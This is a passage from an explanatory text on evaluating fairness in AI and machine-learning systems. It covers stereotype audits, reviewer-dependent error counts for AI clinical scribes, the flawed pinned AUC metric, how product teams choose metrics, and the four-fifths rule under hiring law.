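| Workplace incident | 4.0% | 13.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
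| Hiring memo | 0.5% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

An auditor who used only stories would have flagged all four groups, and one who used only hiring memos would have flagged none. The choice of prompts also affected which group looked worst off. An auditor would have flagged only Christian men using applicant profiles, and only the two Muslim groups using workplace incidents.

The metric may still be reliable, because a model may really stereotype more in some tasks than in others. OpenAI also found the most stereotyping in stories. A team can deal with such differences by reporting each task separately. The word list is a more serious weakness because it counts a "quiet" office or a "traditional" meal as a stereotype, and stories probably contain more such descriptions.

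Random variation can also change the verdict. When the researchers kept the prompts fixed and changed only the random seed, which determines the model's random choices, the rate for the worst-off group varied from 9.4% to 12.5%. Even the hiring memos' clean result is uncertain, because the 4% rate for Muslim men comes from 8 of 200 answers. That gives an interval of about 2% to 8%, so the true rate could be above the limit.

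Vladimirova and colleagues propose that anyone who claims to have made a generative model fairer, or who releases one, should publish a *Fairness Card*. It would state:

- the version of the model, and how the product differs from the underlying model
- the intended users and uses
- the harms examined, and whose perspective defines them
- the groups compared, including combinations of traits
- the prompts, randomness settings, number of answers and treatment of refusals
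- the metrics, the scoring method, and the reasons for any pass mark
- the steps taken to reduce bias, and their side effects
- the plan for monitoring fairness after release.

A card for an academic paper could be shorter, while a card for a commercial product would need to cover its filters and other added layers. One objection is that companies would treat the card as a formality. Vladimirova and colleagues reply that it would at least make the evaluators' choices visible, though they acknowledge that a developer could still pick flattering prompts. Readers could see from a card that a clean result came only from hiring memos, but they would not learn how the model writes stories. To make selective reporting harder, the researchers recommend keeping the prompt families the same across versions and always reporting results for the worst-off group.

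### An error count that depends on the reviewer

Many metrics depend on someone's judgment of what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues measured how much this judgment matters for AI scribes, which draft clinical notes. They ran 142 consultations, none with real patients, through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. An AI model flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review.

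Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had also suggested the possible errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared each suspected error with the transcript. They were instructed to reject it if they could defensibly do so, and a third model settled disagreements. This process confirmed 618 errors, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one. Some were serious. For example, two of the scribes recorded physical examinations that could not have taken place, because the consultations were by telephone.

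The researchers then had Claude re-review 115 of the notes, which had 1,295 suspected errors, under a lenient instruction. It now had to confirm anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the patient's record.

| Reviewer and instruction | Suspected errors confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
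| Both, strict, with a third model for disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing only the instruction, from strict to lenient, multiplied the number of confirmed errors by more than eight. The stricter standard reduces some kinds of error much more than others, which matters for fairness because it may not reduce every group's errors in the same proportion. The strict review confirmed 4.3% of suspected cases of text under the wrong heading, while the lenient review confirmed 88.5%. The comparison between products also changed. Under the strict standard, the share of suspected errors confirmed was 4.5 times as high for one scribe as for another. Under the lenient standard, the largest ratio was 1.2, and two scribes swapped ranks.

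The same could happen with groups of patients, which Fox and colleagues did not compare. If a scribe mostly put details under the wrong heading for one group and recorded wrong doses for another, the second group would look much worse served under a strict review, but the two groups would look similar under a lenient one.

Human reviewers did not settle which standard was right. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. But they also accepted all 13 rejected cases that the researchers had mixed in. The strict review may have rejected real errors, or clinicians may tend to accept whatever somebody flags. A team can test for the second possibility by including some made-up accusations.

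High agreement between reviewers can also be misleading. The two AI reviewers agreed on 86.2% of the suspected errors, but because both rejected most of them, they would have agreed on roughly 75% by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A fairness team should calculate kappa separately for each group, since reviewers may agree well about one group and poorly about another, as they did in OpenAI's study of stereotypes.

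### Four organizations with different measures

When organizations each choose their own metric, buyers cannot compare their products. Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India*, interviewed people from four organizations that build or deploy scribes there. One organization measured how well its scribe recognized important keywords. Another mainly tracked cost and time. A third collected clinicians' ratings and recorded their edits. The fourth had tried evaluating its scribe with a language model and found that the model missed drug names and dosages.

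Each measure may suit the organization that uses it, but a hospital cannot use these measures to find out which scribe works best for patients who mix Hindi and English, since the cheapest scribe might be the worst at recognizing keywords. The evidence comes from four people describing their own organizations, so it does not show how common each practice is.

A shared test would help only if it represented the patients concerned. Jaiswal and colleagues found no large public collection of real Indian consultations. In two simulated Western collections, clinicians spoke about twice as many words as patients, with almost no interruptions. In a simulated Indian collection, patients spoke slightly more than clinicians, and 12% of turns contained an interruption. A scribe could therefore do well on the Western recordings without being tested on conditions common in Indian clinics. Jaiswal and colleagues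 propose a public benchmark based mainly on real consultations, with varied languages, accents and background noise. Organizations could keep their own measures alongside it.

### Faster notes and fewer edits

Hospitals often judge AI scribes by the time they save, which is easy to measure from software logs. *Beyond Time Saved: A Framework for Comprehensive Evaluation of AI Clinical Documentation* (Ekstrom, 2026) reviewed six evaluations of scribes in real clinics. Most measured time savings and clinicians' satisfaction, but none broke down its results by patients' language or demographic group. Five had no data on individual patients.

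If a scribe saves four minutes on each of 90 visits in English but adds two minutes to each of ten visits with an interpreter, the average saving is still 3.4 minutes per visit. Separate figures for the two kinds of visit would show this difference, but not whether the notes were right, since a clinician who overlooks an error also saves the time needed to fix it.

The number of edits has the same weakness, because clinicians can correct only what they notice. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026), medical students acted out visits between Spanish-speaking patients and an English-speaking clinician. The interpreter made 20 deliberate mistakes, ten in translating the patients' words and ten in translating the clinician's. One of the two AI scribes repeated 11 of the mistakes in its notes, including eight from the patients' side,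 and the other repeated 12, including all ten from the patients' side.

In one scene, a patient mentioned not hearing well and the interpreter left it out. One scribe then wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems". A clinician who spoke no Spanish would have heard the same incomplete translation and had no reason to edit the note. Notes for patients who need an interpreter could therefore contain more errors but receive fewer edits. Twenty scripted mistakes cannot show how often this happens in real clinics, but they show why a low number of edits is poor evidence that a note is good.

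The amount of editing also depends heavily on the clinician. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that 84.5% of clinicians were moderate editors, while 13.5% made changes seven to eight times as large on average. If one group of patients mostly sees heavy editors, the scribe will appear to serve that group badly. Comparing the notes of patients who saw the same clinician would reduce this problem.

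Not every edit improves a note, either. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, compared 66,297 sections of AI drafts with the versions that clinicians approved, searching both for words that can stigmatize patients. Such words appeared only in the clinician's version in 6.1% of sections, and only in the AI draft in 3.6%. However, the list included words that are often neutral, such as "control" in "blood pressure under control", which made up about a third of all matches in the AI drafts. The study is therefore better evidence that clinicians edit for many reasons than that they make notes more stigmatizing.

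A hospital could test whether edits are a valid measure by having reviewers who speak the patient's language check a random sample of each group's notes against the recordings. If ten edits correspond to about eight errors for one group and 20 for another, comparing the groups by number of edits is unfair. Ekstrom suggests auditing the scribe in stages, checking first for transcription errors by language, accent and dialect, then for statements attributed to the wrong speaker, and finally for clinical information missing from the note.

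### Pinned AUC, a metric with a flawed formula

A metric can mislead because of its formula, even with plenty of data and careful reviewers. Researchers at Jigsaw, a unit of Google, found this with a metric they had proposed. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied software that scores online comments for toxicity. Early versions gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" because "gay" appeared disproportionately often in toxic comments in the training data.

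A common metric for such software is the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Calculating it separately for each group can miss this bias completely. Suppose the software gives these scores:

| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that mention the group | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Other comments | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The AUC is a perfect 1 in both rows, because toxic comments always score higher than harmless ones. But a website that removed every comment scoring above 0.5 would delete every harmless comment about the group.

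To detect this, Dixon and colleagues proposed the *pinned AUC*. It mixes comments about the group with an equal number from the whole collection, then calculates the AUC of the mixture. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that all the comments from the whole collection are "other" comments. With 100 comments of each kind, half of them toxic, the mixture has 100 harmless and 100 toxic comments, which form 10,000 harmless-toxic pairs. The order is wrong in the 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs that combine a harmless comment about the group with a toxic "other" comment, so the pinned AUC is 0.75, which reveals the bias.

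Suppose that 90 of the 100 comments about the group are toxic. The mixture has 60 harmless and 140 toxic comments, or 8,400 pairs, and the software puts only 10 × 50 = 500 of them in the wrong order. The pinned AUC rises to 0.94, although the software gives the same scores as before and the website would still delete every harmless comment about the group. The metric improves only because there are fewer harmless comments to misjudge. The pinned AUC can also show a false gap between two groups that the software treats identically, if one attracts more abuse than the other.

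The original test could not reveal this flaw because Dixon and colleagues had inserted each identity term into the same set of sentences, half of them toxic, so the share of toxic sentences was the same for every term. Their follow-up, *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), warned that the metric can obscure bias unless evaluators carefully control that share.

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, replaced the pinned AUC with several metrics. Three are AUCs that each compare one kind of harmless comment with one kind of toxic comment:

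| Comparison | AUC in the example |
|---|---|
| Harmless and toxic comments about the group | 1 |
| Harmless comments about the group and other toxic comments | 0 |
| Other harmless comments and toxic comments about the group | 1 |

These values are the same whether 50 or 10 of the group's comments are harmless. The team can also see from the zero that it should expect false positives for the group. Two more metrics detect smaller score shifts that leave harmless and toxic comments in the right order.

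Borkan and colleagues tested their metrics on simulated scores with known differences between groups. Even the full set missed one pattern, in which a group's scores were more spread out but had the same average. Any team can test a metric on invented data like this. The text-prediction team, for example, could relabel ten of group B's useless suggestions as misleading. The weighted total should get worse, and it does, rising from 1,125 to 1,165. The team could then count each of group B's original suggestions twice, without changing the quality of the service. The total would double to 2,250, so the team needs to divide it by the number of suggestions shown before comparing groups of different sizes.

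## How product teams decide between an established metric and a new one

Teams have to weigh even a well-tested new metric against established ones. An *established metric*, such as the acceptance rate of a text-prediction tool, is one that a team or field already uses to judge a system, whether or not anyone designed it to measure fairness. Four of the seven teams that completed the workshops run by Madaio and colleagues had difficulty agreeing whether to judge fairness by new metrics or by their usual ones.

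### Ten teams at three companies

The study involved 33 people from ten teams, including product managers, data scientists and designers. The researchers first interviewed product managers, then invited each team to two 90-minute workshops, held two to six weeks apart. Three teams declined the workshops. The other seven could continue planning their evaluations between sessions, but none did.

Some teams chose quickly by reusing the metrics they already had for overall performance. Most had no standard metric and needed long discussions about what good performance meant. One text-prediction team usually judged its features by how often people accepted suggestions. A member told the researchers that "usage is not a success metric", and that precision and recall also didn't show whether the team was achieving the outcomes it wanted. The team had therefore invented metrics for output quality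 and for how catastrophic failures were.

This team was nevertheless one of the four that struggled to agree. The other three were building a chatbot, a meeting summarizer and a tool that finds skills in résumés. Madaio and colleagues don't describe how the new metrics worked or whether they revealed disparities that the old ones had missed. The study is good evidence that some teams distrust their usual metrics, but it doesn't show that the replacements were better.

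Madaio and colleagues concluded that arguments about metrics often reflected disagreements about what a system was for. For example, someone who thinks a text-prediction tool should save typing may be satisfied with the acceptance rate, while a colleague who thinks it should help people say what they mean will want to count misleading suggestions. Testing the two metrics more carefully would not settle that argument, because the two people disagree about the tool's purpose.

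### A fraud team whose customer chose the metric

A team working on fraud detection had to deal with three groups: the people whose transactions the system might wrongly flag, the companies that ran the money-transfer platforms, and the local government auditors who checked the transactions. One team member said a dispute over how strict the model should be "came close to becoming a literal fight". The side responsible for catching fraud wanted it "as strict as possible", while the business side didn't want to treat almost every client as a fraudster.

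The team eventually got the two sides to meet, and it "gave in to the commercial point of view". Its technical manager said it wasn't the team's role to define the metric, because "the customer defines what is the best metric". The customers were the platform companies. Nobody consulted the people whose transactions the system might wrongly flag. The agreement covered only overall performance, so when the researchers asked about fairness, the team could not choose a fairness metric without going back to its stakeholders.

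The business side's position may have helped honest customers, since a platform also loses money when it blocks a legitimate transfer. But a platform has less reason to care how the errors are distributed. The invented fraud detector from earlier sections raises 20 false alarms, 16 of them in group B, which makes only a fifth of the transactions. If each false alarm costs one dollar in fees, the platform loses $20 however the alarms are divided between the groups, though the division would matter to members of group B.

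### Later interviews with engineers

Engineers who build recommender systems, which choose what people see on shopping and social media sites, seem to invent fairness metrics routinely. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews from 2022 with 11 engineers and researchers at seven large technology companies. The interviewees usually started with metrics from earlier projects and added others as they found new problems. By the end of a typical project, they had written more than five new ones. One reason is that nobody can fully predict how people will respond to recommendations, so some problems appear only after release.

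Inventing metrics this freely causes problems. About half of the engineers had trouble reusing their own company's older fairness metrics because they could find the code but no explanation of its purpose. Yan and colleagues warn that companies may apply different standards to different systems, and that those standards may not have been rigorously tested.

The engineers also had little time to do better, since all of them spent 10% or less of their working time on fairness. Their companies had specialist fairness teams, but these usually joined a project only after release, and most engineers could decide whether to act on the teams' advice. The engineers found legal teams easier to work with because lawyers said no clearly and gave reasons. A written company policy on which fairness metrics to start with might therefore help these engineers more than another metric would.

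Some teams may not measure fairness at all. Among the 26 people interviewed for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, only three used explicit fairness metrics. Twelve reported little or no fairness evaluation, and 11 used ordinary performance metrics as a stand-in (some people belong to more than one category). One participant initially said that a model was fair if its accuracy was above 80%.

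Another of these stand-ins was the *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A hypothetical fraud detector has an overall F1 score of 73%, but its score is 90% for group A and 27% for group B. A team that looked only at the overall score would miss this disparity. The team may not need a new metric, since calculating F1 separately for each group would reveal the problem.

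Business pressures can keep teams from doing an evaluation they know would be better. Smith, Madaio and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on machine learning fairness from universities and industry for *Pragmatic Fairness* (2025). The experts described three constraints: competing interests, a lack of power or access, and difficulty getting support from colleagues. Smith and colleagues write that these constraints lead to "satisficing", or settling for an evaluation that is good enough.

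Several teams in the earlier workshops faced a circular version of the third constraint. Their managers wanted evidence of a disparity before paying for an evaluation, but the teams needed the evaluation to get the evidence. An established metric can help because a team can often break it down by group at little cost. A gap between groups gives the team an argument for funding a better metric, but if the metric shows no gap, managers may wrongly conclude that there is no disparity.

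### What a few dozen interviews can support

Small interview studies are good at finding problems and explaining how they arise, but poor at estimating how common those problems are. If 30% of all teams had a particular problem, a random sample of ten would include at least one affected team 97% of the time. But even if the seven workshop teams had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of teams that struggle to agree on a metric would run from about 25% to 84%.

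Madaio and colleagues recruited partly through message boards about AI fairness, so they probably reached people who already cared about the subject. Six of the seven teams in their workshops worked on language technology. *Practitioner Insights* did not mention fairness when recruiting, to avoid favoring people interested in it. This difference in recruitment may partly explain why *Practitioner Insights* found so few people using fairness metrics, while Madaio and colleagues found teams inventing them. The participants in the two studies also differed in their employers, countries and kinds of work.

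A survey can show how widely interview findings apply. *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018) interviewed 35 practitioners and then surveyed 267 others to see how common the main themes were. A similar survey about metrics could ask whether teams have replaced an established metric, who made the decision and what happened afterwards. Until someone does this, the interviews are evidence that disputes over metrics occur at several large companies, but not that they occur at most companies.

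### The case for keeping an established metric

The best reason to keep an established metric is that a team can compare this year's system with last year's, and sometimes with a competitor's. Speech recognition researchers still use word error rate largely for this reason. The argument is weaker for a metric that only one company uses, since that company can often recalculate old results with a new metric if it kept the data.

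An established metric may also come with a known threshold. A fraud team might know that other detectors in its industry typically find 80% of fraud, which would help it judge its own recall. But a threshold for overall performance doesn't show how large a gap between groups is acceptable. The invented detector has an overall recall of 80%, but its recall is 90% for one group and 40% for the other.

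Existing software makes some metrics much easier to use. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found that research relies heavily on a few measures. The most common kind, used in 26 studies, averages the gaps between groups in recall and false positive rate. Many of the same studies also compared how often each group got a favorable result (25 studies in all) or compared recall (24 in all). Free toolkits can calculate such measures automatically, but they are less useful for systems that don't make yes-or-no decisions, such as text predictors.

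Another argument is that a team using an established metric has less freedom to choose a flattering one. This is true only if the field has settled on a single metric and a single way of reporting it. Otherwise, a team can choose among several respectable options. The invented fraud detector again shows how much this matters:

| | Group A | Group B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions not flagged | 95% | 90% | 0.95 |
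| Accuracy | 99% | 89% | 0.90 |
| Recall | 90% | 40% | 0.44 |
| Precision | 90% | 20% | 0.22 |

A company could truthfully report that its accuracy for group B was 90% of its accuracy for group A and leave out the other results. It can also state the gap as a difference or a ratio. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that this choice can affect the result.

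A new metric gives a team more freedom to make its product look good, because the team also chooses the labels and severity weights. But a team can just as easily keep an established metric for the same reason. If users in both groups accept 31% of a text-prediction tool's suggestions, its developer has an obvious reason to prefer acceptance rate to a count of misleading suggestions. This risk is therefore a better argument for choosing metrics before seeing the results than for choosing established ones.

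### The case for a new metric

The case for a new metric is strongest when the established one cannot detect the harm. A simple test is whether the harm could double without changing the score. In the labeled sample from the text-prediction tool, group B received 650 useless, 45 misleading and five demeaning suggestions, for a total of 700 failures. If the misleading suggestions rose to 90 and the useless ones fell to 605, the total would still be 700. A team that worries about misleading suggestions therefore needs to count them separately.

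In *Measuring the Immeasurable*, a dissertation based on five studies with more than 100 people, Smith (2025) observes that researchers often adopt standard definitions of fairness and assume that these apply in every context. This can lead to uninformative measurements and harmful decisions. In *Fairness On The Ground*, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) cite research on lending in which equalizing the rate of wrongly refused loans between races would predictably lower the credit scores of some Black borrowers. A likely reason is that the lender may approve more loans that people cannot repay. A metric that included the cost of default to the borrower would show this problem.

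New metrics can also account for severity, as the text-prediction team wanted. But several teams in the workshops had no way to ask affected people how bad an error was, so they would have had to guess. One participant suggested multiplying the harm by the share of users who belong to the affected group. If a team gives an insult a weight of 50 and a minor annoyance a weight of 1, an insult that affects 100 people scores 5,000 and an annoyance that affects 10,000 people scores 10,000, so the team would fix the annoyance first. Madaio and colleagues warn that this kind of calculation can favor large groups over smaller, more marginalized ones. Reporting severity and the number of people separately would keep that choice visible.

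A third argument is that an established metric may leave people out, which is often a reason to change the data rather than the formula. If some victims never report fraud, the team can still use recall, but it needs a better estimate of how many frauds occurred. If unhappy users have left, the team can calculate the usual success rate for everyone who started. Such changes are easier to explain to colleagues than an unfamiliar formula, but the new figures may not be comparable with old ones.

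New metrics also have practical drawbacks. If each suggestion takes 30 seconds to label, labeling the sample of 2,000 takes about 17 hours every time the team repeats it, while measuring the acceptance rate takes almost no work. A new metric may also contain a mistake that nobody notices for some time, as happened with the pinned AUC. A team may reasonably decide to track the acceptance rate every day, even though it is less relevant, and repeat the labeled measurement every few months.

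### Reporting both and choosing before the results

A team can often keep its established metric to compare with past results and add a new one to measure the harm. It then has to decide what to do when the two metrics conflict. Suppose the text-prediction tool's acceptance rate is still 31% for both groups after the update, but the gap in misleading suggestions exceeds the limit the team set in advance. The update then fails. Without that limit, supporters of the update could cite the acceptance rate and critics could cite the misleading suggestions.

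Choosing a metric in advance also reduces the role of luck. Suppose a team tries five metrics, each with a 20% chance of missing a real gap. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one misses the gap is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%. The chance would be lower if their errors tend to coincide, but a team that picked its metric afterwards would still have a good chance of finding one that shows no gap.

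A team should be open to adding metrics later, because the engineers Yan and colleagues studied often discovered unexpected problems after release. But one engineer acknowledged that repeatedly adjusting a model in response to new user data risked a kind of confirmation bias. A sensible compromise is to publish the results for the metrics chosen in advance, label any added later as exploratory, and check those on data that wasn't used to choose them.

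Someone also needs to be responsible for the decision. Bakalar and colleagues describe an approach at Facebook that separates three questions: whether the product's goals are fair, including how it should balance different people's interests; whether its policies turn those goals into suitable rules; and whether the models and human reviewers apply the rules equally well for each group. A team lists the benefits and drawbacks for each group, someone explicitly decides how to trade them off, and the team then measures whether the system achieves the intended balance.

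This helps engineers see when a dispute is not about measurement. If the people responsible for a fraud detector disagree about how many honest customers they may block to catch one more fraud, engineers cannot settle the question with data. Madaio and colleagues doubt that companies can cleanly separate such questions from measurement, because business pressures influence both the goals and the measurements. The fraud team they describe is an example. It treated the choice of metric as the customer's decision, but that choice also determined whose errors the team would try to reduce.

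### Negotiating a metric with people outside the company

One way to include other people is a procedure called EARN Fairness, which stands for Explain, Ask, Review and Negotiate. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *EARN Fairness*, designed it for people with no knowledge of AI:

1. Each person uses an interactive program that explains eight fairness metrics with charts and individual cases.
2. The person chooses three favorites, says how large a gap is acceptable, and gives reasons.
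3. A group reviews the definitions together.
4. The group negotiates until it agrees on a metric or a combination of metrics.

The researchers tried this with 18 people and a model that predicted whether bank customers had good or bad credit. Each person attended a one-hour individual session. The researchers then split them into three groups of six, each with a mix of preferences, for another one-hour session, which one person missed. Everyone in a group had to approve its final choice.

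The participants' favorites differed from those of experts. Luo and colleagues describe *demographic parity*, which compares how often each group gets a favorable result, as the most widely used metric in research. Nobody ranked it first. Three others were more popular:

- Seven people preferred *conditional statistical parity*, which makes the same comparison only among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as having the same type of job.
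- Six preferred *counterfactual fairness*, which asks whether a person's result would change if only a trait such as age or gender were different.
- Five preferred *consistency*, which compares each person's result with those of the five most similar people.

Two participants ranked the last two equally. Participants also disagreed about how large a gap between groups was acceptable. Their limits ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points and averaged about nine.

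All three groups reached agreement by combining metrics. The first voted until it had two options left, then split three to three. It decided to use conditional statistical parity for the whole system and counterfactual fairness when an individual complained. In the second group, everyone explained their preferences, but nobody changed their mind. A vote also failed because the group required a unanimous result, so it combined all three popular metrics. The third group held a debate, which a few people dominated, and decided to check counterfactual fairness before conditional statistical parity.

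This is encouraging evidence that people without technical training can discuss fairness metrics and reach an agreement, but weaker evidence that they will choose metrics that detect the harm. Suppose a lender is less willing to approve people with short credit histories, and most of them are young. Changing only a person's age would not affect the result, so counterfactual fairness would show no problem. Conditional statistical parity would show none either if it compared young people only with older people whose histories were equally short. Demographic parity would show that young people were approved less often, though the participants might still consider that acceptable.

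One participant recognized part of this problem, noting that employment and credit history could be related to age. Another saw that changing someone's age, gender or foreign-worker status had little effect on the model's predictions. The groups might have given both weaknesses more attention if they had tested their chosen metrics on invented cases with known disparities.

The experiment was also easier than a negotiation inside a company, because all the participants were members of the public and none stood to lose money if the group chose a strict metric. In the fraud team's dispute, the platform companies could have refused to buy a system they didn't like. A company using EARN Fairness for such a system should include customers whose transfers it has wrongly blocked, and decide in advance what happens if the group cannot agree. Luo and colleagues had prepared a voting method in which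 people rank the options, but a majority vote can ignore a small group that is affected by most of the errors.

Participants could choose only from metrics that experts had already selected. A text-prediction team would have to add its own metrics to the list and explain them equally well. This would take time, and eight participants found the existing program mentally demanding. It may still take less effort than building a metric that the people it is meant to protect consider irrelevant.

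### When a law supplies the metric

In hiring, a law may choose the metric. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers certain automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The audit must include an *impact ratio* for groups defined by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these:

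impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

For example, if a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. For tools that produce scores, auditors can compare the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio.

The advantage of such a rule is that every audit contains a comparable figure, and an employer cannot replace it with a more flattering one. But the impact ratio only compares how often a tool selects people, and says nothing about whether it selects the right ones. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply for a job and are equally likely to be qualified:

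| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Applicants selected | 40 | 40 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 36 | 20 |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 72% | 40% |

The tool selects 40% of each group, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But a qualified man is almost twice as likely to be selected as a qualified woman, and for women the tool is no better than choosing at random.

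Because the city's law has no pass mark, readers of an audit may compare the ratio with 0.8, the threshold in the *four-fifths rule*. Under this US guideline, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate may be a sign of discrimination. Luo and colleagues describe 0.8 as a fairness threshold under US law, and some fairness toolkits include it. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) argues that this is a misunderstanding. *Disparate impact* is the legal term for a practice that disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally, and a court needs much more than a ratio to find it.

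Watkins and Chen trace the 80% rule to guidance from California in 1972. According to one account, its drafters wanted a statistical test, but the officials applying the guidance could not run one. Some favored a threshold of 70% and others 90%, so they settled on 80%. Federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 to decide which cases deserved closer attention, and said it was "not intended as a legal definition".

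The four-fifths rule can mislead in both directions because it doesn't account for the number of applicants. If an employer selects five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, which fails the rule, but a difference of two people could easily be due to chance. If it selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.84, which passes, but the gap is extremely unlikely to be due to chance. Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, and Watkins and Chen cite a federal case in which passing the four-fifths rule was not a sufficient defense.

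A toolkit that divides one selection rate by another covers only part of what courts consider in a discrimination case. Courts also consider whom to compare. In a dispute about firefighters in Brooklyn, for instance, the relevant population might be the residents of Brooklyn or of all New York City. An employer can then argue that the practice is necessary for its business, which may lead to a search for a less discriminatory alternative.

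The ratio is even harder to interpret outside hiring. The fraud detector leaves 95% of group A's transactions and 90% of group B's unflagged, which gives a ratio of 0.95 and would pass a threshold of 0.8. If the team counts flags instead, the rates are 5% and 10%, so the detector flags group B twice as often. Neither ratio shows that the detector misses six of group B's ten frauds.

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to deprioritize disparate-impact enforcement. The order could not repeal the federal statute that lets job applicants sue over disparate impact, and it left New York City's law in place.

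Regulators have a practical reason to use selection rates. An employer knows whom it selected, but it rarely learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job. To get some evidence about accuracy, the employer could have trained assessors review a random sample of applications from each group, including rejected ones, without showing them the tool's decisions. It could then publish the share of each group's qualified applicants that the tool selected, alongside the impact ratio.
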